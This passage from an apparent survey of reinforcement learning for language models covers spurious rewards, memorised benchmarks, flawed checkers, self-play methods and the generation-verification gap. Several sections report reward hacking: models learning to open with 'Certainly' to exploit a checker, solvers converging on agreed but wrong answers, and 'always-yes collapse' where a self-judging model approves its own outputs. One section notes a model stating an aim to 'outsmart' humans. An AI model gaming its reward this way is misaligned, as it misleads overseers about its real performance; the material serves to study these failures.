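| Majority vote of the original model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards. Even the Qwen model gained much less on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. On that test, rewards based on the true answers worked clearly better than the others, which changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

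The incorrect reward may have carried some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward still encourages mostly sound reasoning. Some of the answers labeled wrong may also be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which 16.4% of supposedly wrong labels were correct. But a coin flip carries no information about the answer, so the improvement from coin-flip rewards must come from the model or the training algorithm.

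### Strengthening a habit

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Making the model start its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

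Shao and colleagues think random rewards strengthen this habit through GRPO's clip. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without the clip the pushes should cancel. Once the probability has risen by 20%, the clip blocks further increases but still allows decreases. After a 20% fall, it does the reverse.

*Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this favours common tokens. A token with a probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the upper limit, so it never does. It can hit the lower limit, but the remaining pushes then raise it again. A token with a probability of 50% can hit either limit, at 40% or 60%, so it doesn't get this advantage.

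When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and the model didn't write more code. But results without clipping varied widely, and some runs improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and got a different result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger. The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this size comparison, because with random rewards the larger part of the update averages out to zero over many steps, whereas a small push that always goes the same way adds up.

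Writing more code can't explain all of the score gains either. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses containing "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score by as much as before.

### Questions the model had seen

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the benchmark questions before reinforcement learning. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

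| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem's text. It had evidently seen many of the problems before, probably with solutions.

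To test rewards on unseen problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. They trained on 700 problems of each length and held back 300. Exact answers were rare because many had long decimals, so the true reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The software adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 107.5 when the correct one is 108 would earn about 0.75.

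With this reward, the Qwen model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversing the true reward quickly destroyed the model's performance. Small gains from random and incorrect rewards on the 5-step problems faded on the 10-step ones.

This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused the MATH-500 gains, because the two tests differ in more than how familiar the model was with the problems. Long decimal calculations leave less room for choosing a better method, and the model was less certain of its answers to them.

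In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards. They treated questions as memorised if the model's answers went from wrong to right. When they restored some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20, accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78% in the same test, so the reset removed more than half of the gain. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

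These layers may do more than recall answers. Restoring them also lowered accuracy on the selected Minerva questions from 88% to 72%, although Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised Minerva problems. When retested, the original model correctly answered 78% of the MATH-500 questions it had supposedly got wrong, so it probably just answered some of them inconsistently.

A more targeted test weakened a few neurons only when a detector flagged a question as probably memorised. This reversed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 answers that had changed from wrong to right, and none on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Recall therefore explains some of the gain, but this test leaves most of it unexplained.

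### Stronger models

Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a model's strength on the training problems matters more than memorisation. With random rewards, a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps before training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, although it may have seen the benchmark.

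One possible mechanism is lower entropy, which should help a model whose most likely answers are mostly right, but this alone doesn't explain the gains. In these experiments, clipping lowered entropy and removing it raised entropy, yet scores sometimes improved in both cases. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

The researchers also calculate how much useful signal a coin flip destroys. If c of the G responses in a group are right, the expected loss is

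E[loss] = c(G − c) / G

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are, which helps explain why training is steadier in strong models. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are right, and it always equals the entire signal that true rewards would have provided. The formula shows that strong models have less to lose, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

Memorisation may explain part of the Llama result, but not all of it. The distilled model's base and teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500. The explanations can also combine, because an algorithm that makes likely tokens more likely would reinforce a memorised answer as readily as a habit of writing code.

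### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Real checkers are much better than a coin flip, but they make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. They had often been rejected because the model wrote the answer in a different form. Software tests and model judges more often err by accepting wrong responses.

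If the errors are random, their effect depends on

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

where FPR is the share of wrong responses the checker accepts and FNR is the share of right responses it rejects. Suppose a checker for the restaurant problem accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of right ones. Right responses then earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap between them is J, or 0.6, instead of 1 with a perfect checker. Training still favours $108, but with a weaker signal. A coin flip has a J of 0, and a checker with a negative J favours wrong answers.

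Suppose a second checker is perfect, except that it accepts any response beginning with "Certainly". If the model is right 35% of the time and starts 2% of its responses this way, the checker misjudges only about 1.3% of responses, compared with 17% for the first checker. But a response that begins with "Certainly" always gets a reward of 1, while the others average 0.35, so training makes the word more common. Once every response starts with it, every reward is 1 and GRPO has no learning signal.

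*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested flawed checkers in controlled experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on arithmetic tasks reached 85.6% with a clean checker but stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. Rewarding the same word had helped Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, where writing code was associated with better answers. A flaw that worked only half the time didn't cause a similar plateau or collapse, because the model didn't learn to exploit it.

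Using a perfect checker at every tenth step made the plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

Models can tolerate far more random error. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. J therefore predicts the direction of learning better than it predicts whether a given model will remain stable.

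Some systematic errors are also fairly harmless because the model can't turn them into extra reward. In one study, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

### Cheap judges

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test with real judges. The researchers chose 12 of 52 models to grade responses against rubrics, then used these judges to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on tasks in medicine, finance and law. They counted a judge's grade as an error if it disagreed with a reference judge (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5), but all three reference judges agreed on only 81.5% of criteria in one sample.

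The table shows seven of the judges and the scores of the models they trained on a mixed set of HealthBench questions. The error rates and J are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge used in training | Wrongly accepts (%) | Wrongly rejects (%) | J | 8B model's score (%) | 4B model's score (%) | 1.7B model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 10 | 0.74 | 42 | 41 | 33 |
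| GPT oss 20B | 20 | 10 | 0.70 | 37 | 36 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 25 | 17 | 0.58 | 45 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 | 30 | 0.53 | 46 | no result | no result |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41 | 20 | 0.39 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| LFM2 24B | 68 | 24 | 0.08 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| No training | | | | 33 | 38 | 29 |

The Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B judges had almost the same J, but the 8B model being trained scored 45% after training with the Gemma judge and 11% after training with the Qwen judge. Plesner and colleagues don't know why training with the Qwen judge failed. GRPO depends on a judge ranking responses to the same question correctly, and agreement on individual criteria doesn't show whether it does. The error rates also come from a fixed set of responses, and a judge may make different mistakes as the model changes.

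LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to random, did the most damage to the smallest model. That model's average response shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

Cheap judges could be very effective. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across the three fields, the 8B models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point lower on average than those trained with the best judge in each comparison. But the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a model with any of the expensive reference judges. They also didn't repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences may be noise.

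The paper's title best describes the results for its largest model. On the mixed medical questions, 11 of the 12 judges raised the 8B model's score, but only 3 of the 11 judges with completed runs raised the 1.7B model's.

### Controls for claims of learning without concrete rewards

A claim that a model has learned without concrete rewards should hold in more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. When Shao and colleagues tried test-time reinforcement learning on other families, the gains often disappeared.

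Researchers should also test on problems newer than the model, or generate fresh ones. Newly published questions can still resemble old ones, so it helps to check whether the model can complete the questions from partial text.

They should then train a copy of the model on random rewards. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, majority voting raised the MATH-500 score by 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards did. A copy trained on a format reward can reveal gains that come from presenting answers properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. This can be a demanding test, because Wu and colleagues found that much of the Qwen model's apparent gain only brought it up to its original score without a chat template.

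Finally, training has to run long enough for a collapse to appear. With majority voting, this often took hundreds of steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final version of the model, and tracking a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the reward.

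## Can a model keep improving on problems it writes itself?

A model can improve for a while by training on problems it writes itself, but most of these training loops level off or decline after a few rounds. The problems tend to become repetitive or needlessly complicated. Without an outside check, the answers used for training also become less accurate as the problems get harder. The loops that kept improving longest still relied on an outside check, such as a proof checker or a ready-made reward model.

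### How two roles produce new problems

A fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did and the games stayed useful.

In self-play for language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. Both usually start as the same model. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Once the solver masters one kind of problem, the proposer stops earning rewards for it and has to write harder ones.

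The rules of a board game determine who wins, but no such rules exist for a newly written problem, so each method needs another source of correct answers. Each method also needs a way to avoid rewarding the proposer for problems that teach the solver nothing.

### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short programs and inputs for them, then ran each program in Python to get the output. They could then make a problem with a known answer by hiding the program, the input or the output.

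Suppose the program computes restaurant bills. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and an order and has to predict the total, $108. In an abduction task, the solver sees the program and the total and has to find any order that costs $108, such as a $30 appetizer with three $20 main courses. In an induction task, the solver sees several orders with their totals and a short description, and has to write the program. The software holds back half of the examples for testing, so a program that only lists the totals the solver has seen will fail.

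Before a problem can enter the training data, its program must run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output twice. The proposer's reward then depends on r̄, the solver's average success rate over several attempts:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the formula favours the hardest problems the solver can still solve. With eight attempts, a problem the solver solves once gets a reward of 0.875, and one it solves four times gets 0.5.

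Absolute Zero started its loop from a single trivial program that returns its input unchanged. Without using any human-written problems, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests. The overall average was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which used 57,000 of them. However, that model started from a different version of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the same version, it reached 46.8%.

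Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written mathematics problems. It also sometimes wrote worrying text, including a stated aim to "outsmart" both machines and less intelligent humans. The researchers conclude that training without human-written tasks still needs oversight.

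Training the proposer mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems, the overall average fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier problems, which its new ones were supposed to differ from.

The same design can work wherever software can compute an answer. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies it to optimisation problems and uses specialised software to compute the correct values.

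### R-Zero: votes supply the answers

Python can't run an ordinary word problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore used the solver's majority vote as the answer. For each new question, the solver writes ten responses. If p̂ is the share that match the most common answer, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's responses agree, and a penalty lowers it for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The software keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten responses agree, and the solver trains on them, treating the most common answer as correct.

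If four of the ten responses to the restaurant problem give $96, the proposer gets a reward of 0.8, the question passes the filter, and the solver trains on the wrong answer. The method is designed to find questions on which the winning answer has weak support, and those are also the questions on which the vote is most likely to be wrong.

R-Zero nevertheless worked at first. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. Training on human-labelled problems gave about the same result (49.0%), and using both gave 51.3%. With an untrained proposer, the solver reached 45.0%, so training the proposer contributed more here than in Absolute Zero. Two models derived from Llama improved less, by 2.7 points with 3 billion weights and 2.1 points with 8 billion.

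To check the pseudo-labels, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, 79% of the pseudo-labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder, as the solver from the first round answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round ones. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the exact figures are uncertain, but we would expect this decline when the same model has to answer ever harder questions without help.

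In the fourth round, the four-billion-weight model's average score fell to 46.5%. A 0.6-billion-weight model had peaked after one round. Both still scored well above where they started.

Running self-improvement methods for longer doesn't seem to help. *StudyBench* (2026) tested five of them on Qwen3-8B, including R-Zero, which used 614 GPU-hours. All five ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) compares this stage to self-distillation with nothing left to learn.

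### Problems that are hard for the wrong reasons

Wrong answers can't be the only cause, because loops with a reliable checker also stall. Bailey, Wen and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), using the proof checker Lean. They asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, to prove 3,323 mathematical statements. For each statement the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one for practice.

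When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, its statements became convoluted. Late in training, more than 80% had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original statements. The conclusions were also nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these practice problems, but they helped it less with the original ones.

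Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, to prevent this. It is a frozen copy of the starting model that scores how relevant and how clearly stated each practice problem is. The proposer's reward becomes

R = (1 − s) × g

where s is the solver's success rate and g is the Guide's score. A problem earns nothing if the solver never proves it or if it is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

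The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to estimate what share of the statements each method would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers removed some of the data. Both versions clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the original statements. That advantage disappeared when the proposer had neither the Guide nor access to the unproved statements, so most of the benefit came from aiming the practice at real problems. A proposer that never trained was better than none, but the solver soon mastered everything it wrote.

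After 200 rounds and about 1,600 attempts at each statement, the model had proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts at each. The comparison shows what long training can achieve, but the numbers of attempts are too unequal to show that the smaller model is the better prover.

The solver can also stall the loop. With one common training algorithm, its responses lost nearly all their variety, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

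The model wrote and judged its own practice problems, but Lean checked the proofs, and the original statements came mostly from human-written mathematics. The researchers also revised the Guide's instructions by hand after reading the flawed problems it had let through.

### Problems that are too much alike

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and found another weakness. The proposer's questions lost most of their variety between the first round and the second. A standard measure of repeated wording barely changed, because the proposer kept rewording a small number of question types. R-Zero's existing penalty for similar wording didn't prevent this.

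One remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random share of tokens while the proposer writes. If the proposer has learned to begin every question with "A family orders", blocking the token for "family" forces it to begin differently. The blocked tokens change with each batch, so the proposer can't settle on a substitute either.

Five rounds of ordinary R-Zero raised the average score of a solver with eight billion weights on six mathematics tests from 38.9% to 39.4%. With dropout blocking 25% of tokens, the average was 43.8%. About two-fifths of that 4.4-point difference came from the AMC, which has only 40 problems and on which the results without dropout varied widely. For a solver with four billion weights, blocking 25% of tokens lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%.

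To test the problems separately from the loop, Dineen and colleagues took the final-round problems from the larger models and kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. A fresh four-billion-weight model averaged 41.3% after training on the problems from the dropout run and 38.2% after training on those from the ordinary run. Variety in the problems therefore helps even when the answers are right.

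But dropout doesn't make the answers correct. In this version of R-Zero, the solver trained on the answer the proposer gave with each question. The share of correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to about 32–39% in the last, with or without dropout. Among the larger models' final problems of suitable difficulty, GPT-4.1-mini judged more answers correct with dropout (325) than without (163), but they made up a smaller share of the problems (23% compared with 32%).

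The method lowered scores when a larger model wrote problems for a smaller one, and neither version of R-Zero reliably improved a small model that had already learned to follow instructions.

### A gate on what enters training

Chen and colleagues' survey describes stability as the central finding of research on self-play. Researchers have mostly tried to achieve it by improving the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of problems that enter the training data matters more.

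In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python functions and predicted what they would print. A gate let a problem into training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter.

They also varied the rewards for the solver and the proposer. The solver's reward depended either on matching the true output or on agreement, the share of its 16 rollouts that gave the same answer. The proposer got a higher reward when the solver did worse, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

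The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python (%) | Tiny language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
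| On | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

With the gate on, the model learned Python under every combination of rewards, even when neither reward used the true output. Training collapsed under all of these combinations when the gate was off.

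Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer in every rollout, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to the maximum and their accuracy was close to zero. Pu and colleagues found that bad problems did harm by earning high rewards, because agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous problems. Solvers rewarded for true outputs also failed, because the training data filled up with programs whose output could change from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

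In the tiny language, outputs can't be ambiguous, and without a gate, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. The finding that none of the rewards is enough on its own therefore applies to Python, where a program can lack a definite answer. The gains with the gate on are less certain in the tiny language because the test had only 150 problems.

Basing the proposer's reward on true outputs can make a run collapse faster. This happened in Python with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured problems, which make it easier for the solver's rollouts to converge on one answer. The evidence is a difference in speed between two runs that both ended near zero. The effect may not be general, because in the tiny language the run that used true outputs in the proposer's reward ended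 at 38%, compared with 18% for the other.

The gate also has to be strict. The researchers let through a random share of the programs that failed the check, and based the rewards on agreement and claimed outputs. When they let through 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when they let through 20%, but it was 0.4% when they let through 40%. A broader average over several tasks stayed close to its starting level, so it didn't show this collapse.

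A gate that lets through 40% of bad programs and rejects no good ones has a J of 0.6 on the previous section's measure. Training on a fixed set of questions has worked with much noisier checkers. In self-play, however, bad problems also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors build up.

### What the gate relies on

The gate is itself a form of outside verification. Even when the solver's reward came from agreement among its rollouts, with no check on which answer was right, Python had confirmed that each problem had a repeatable answer. Ordinary word problems have no equivalent test. If a proposer writes a restaurant problem and leaves out the size of the tip, no program reports an error, and the solver's rollouts may still agree on a total.

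R-Zero filters questions by how much the solver's answers agree. Dineen and colleagues point out that disagreement can't distinguish a hard question from a faulty one. A language model could check whether questions make sense, but it could miss the same faults as the proposer.

Well-posed problems may not be enough either. The DAPO competition problems have definite answers, but models trained on majority votes for those problems collapsed in experiments by He and colleagues and by Shafayat and colleagues. The majority answer may be unusually likely to be correct when the task is predicting the output of short programs. Pu and colleagues tested only one model, with four billion weights, for up to 700 steps.

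The gate doesn't keep the supply of problems going. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training data. In the run that used true outputs for both rewards, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver practised on stored problems, and stopped improving after about 440. Loosening the gate didn't help, mainly because too few problems were at the right difficulty. The researchers suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

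### J-Zero: a judge that learns too

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to tasks without a single right answer. The proposer writes requests, such as one for a resignation email or a travel plan, and a judge scores the solver's responses from 0 to 1. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition. The solver then trains on the requests where its scores vary most.

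As the solver improves, a fixed judge may no longer be able to tell its better responses from its worse ones. Chu and colleagues therefore retrain the judge in every round on pairs of responses. Using the judge's own scores to label the pairs would reinforce its biases, so they make two assumptions instead. They assume that the solver's response is better than the proposer's response to the same request, because only the solver has practised answering. They also assume that a response assembled from answers to several smaller tasks is better than one written in a single attempt. The judge's loss on a pair is

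L = −log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

where J is the judge's raw score for a response to request x, y⁺ is the response assumed to be better, y⁻ is the other one, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If y⁺ leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13.

The assumptions were often wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the responses, it rated the solver's above the proposer's in 88% of pairs at first and in about 66% later. It rated the assembled response higher in only 21% of pairs in the first round, but in more than half from the fourth round and in 70% to 80% later. Much of the judge's early training data therefore marked the worse response as the better one. The judge's accuracy on an independent test of reward models still rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gain on pairs in which the better response had the plainer style.

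The next table compares J-Zero with R-Zero and with G-Zero, a self-play method for open-ended tasks that doesn't use a judge. The checkable average covers 11 benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The open-ended average covers three benchmarks that other language models grade.

| Starting model | Benchmarks | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
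| Qwen3-4B-Base | Checkable | 44.9 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Checkable | 50.7 | 55.0 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Open-ended | 13.2 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Checkable | 44.1 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Open-ended | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |

With the smaller Qwen model, J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second. Ten rounds are only 150 training steps for the solver, and many models trained on majority votes took longer than that to collapse, so the experiment may have been too short to show a collapse. The gains were small with Llama, which had already learned to follow instructions. The Qwen base models had not, so part of their improvement may come from learning to respond like an assistant.

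J-Zero uses no human-written requests or answers in training, but its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with eight billion weights. When the researchers retrained this judge along with the model, the smaller Qwen model gained 9.5 points on the checkable benchmarks and 11.2 on the open-ended ones. When they kept the judge fixed, the model still made most of those gains, improving by 7.8 and 6.8 points respectively. Retraining the judge also kept scores rising after the third round, when scores with the fixed judge levelled off. For every method, the researchers used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to report.

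## What does theory say about improvement without outside verification?

In theory, a model can improve without outside verification, but only by making better use of what it already contains. It can learn to immediately give answers it used to find only by sampling many responses or checking its work. But it can't learn a fact neither its weights nor its questions imply, or correct a mistake it repeats whenever it checks. Theorists haven't yet determined how much outside verification a model needs to overcome these limits.

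### The generation-verification gap

A model that trains on its own judgements has to be better at judging answers than at producing them. It can generally be expected to be, because producing an answer takes a search. Motwani and colleagues point out that anyone with a verifier can also generate answers by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference between the two abilities is the computation this search requires.

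Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure. If J(f) is the average score of a generator f, and f[w(û_g)] is the same generator after the scores û_g from a verifier g have reweighted its responses, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In the simplest case, the verifier accepts or rejects each response, and the gap is the accuracy of the accepted responses minus the accuracy of all responses. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

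In the restaurant problem, the model gives the correct answer, $108, in 35% of its responses, $96 in 40% and other totals in 25%. Suppose its checks catch every kind of error except a missing appetizer. It then accepts $108 and $96 and rejects the rest, so 35 of every 75 accepted responses are correct, or 46.7%. The gap is 11.7 points (46.7% minus 35%). If training then reproduces the accepted responses exactly, the model answers $96 in 53% of cases and $108 in 47%. Its checks no longer reject anything, so the gap is zero and the loop stops with the wrong answer still more common than the correct one.

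Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses per question and judged each response once, for example by reasoning about it and then scoring it from 1 to 10. On grade-school and competition mathematics, very small models had no gap with nearly every judging method. For larger models, the researchers divided the gap by the room left for improvement, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point. With the more reliable judging methods, this relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, but the absolute gap did not.

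The task mattered as much as the model. The table shows accuracy and the gap for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (weights) | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

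Checking a trivia answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so filtering its own answers hardly helps a model. A finished Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model could do the checking, so the smaller ones couldn't benefit from this.

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on grade-school mathematics, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at about the same rate in models of 7 to 72 billion weights. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. In the two smaller models, part of the first round's gain came only from learning the required answer format.

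### Models that already check themselves

The gap can be close to zero in stronger models too. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They used almost the same measure, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Qwen3 models and models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 gained very little from judging their own answers, but gained more when a model from another family judged those answers. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the ones it was grading, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers.

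This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the gap grows with scale, but they studied older base models, and Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in older families. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have little left to gain from a separate check because they already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 responses and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% in the older models. These counts don't prove the explanation. The researchers also limited responses to 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a final answer, which may have removed many of the problems on which a check would matter most.

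The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same weakness in advanced reasoning models, which produce good solutions but struggle to tell whether a solution is correct when they don't have the true answer. Yang and colleagues call the gap "illusory" in some settings and describe a "blind spot", reported by Tsui in 2025, in which a model can correct an error in a user's text but miss the identical error in its own.

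Training can also eliminate an initial gap. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes "always-yes collapse", in which a model that judges its own responses during training starts approving almost all of them. The model uses the same weights to write and judge responses, so training can raise the reward by making the judgments more lenient instead of making the answers better. Filtering with a judge that accepts everything leaves the mix of responses unchanged, so the gap is zero by definition.

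### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Trivia does have a gap, but only for facts that a model has partly learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for an imaginary disease, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of each fact. At every stage, they asked each model to state the fact, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one.

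The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it, and in most cases the gap closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real data. They could neither state nor verify rarely mentioned facts, such as old lottery numbers, but could do both for well-covered ones, such as recent stock index prices. For facts in between, they were better at verifying answers than stating them.

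This may explain the trivia results in *Mind the Gap*, since a filter can't help with facts that a model either knows well or doesn't know at all. The two studies also differ in whose answers the model judged. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidate answers, and a model may reject a wrong answer more easily when it didn't write it.

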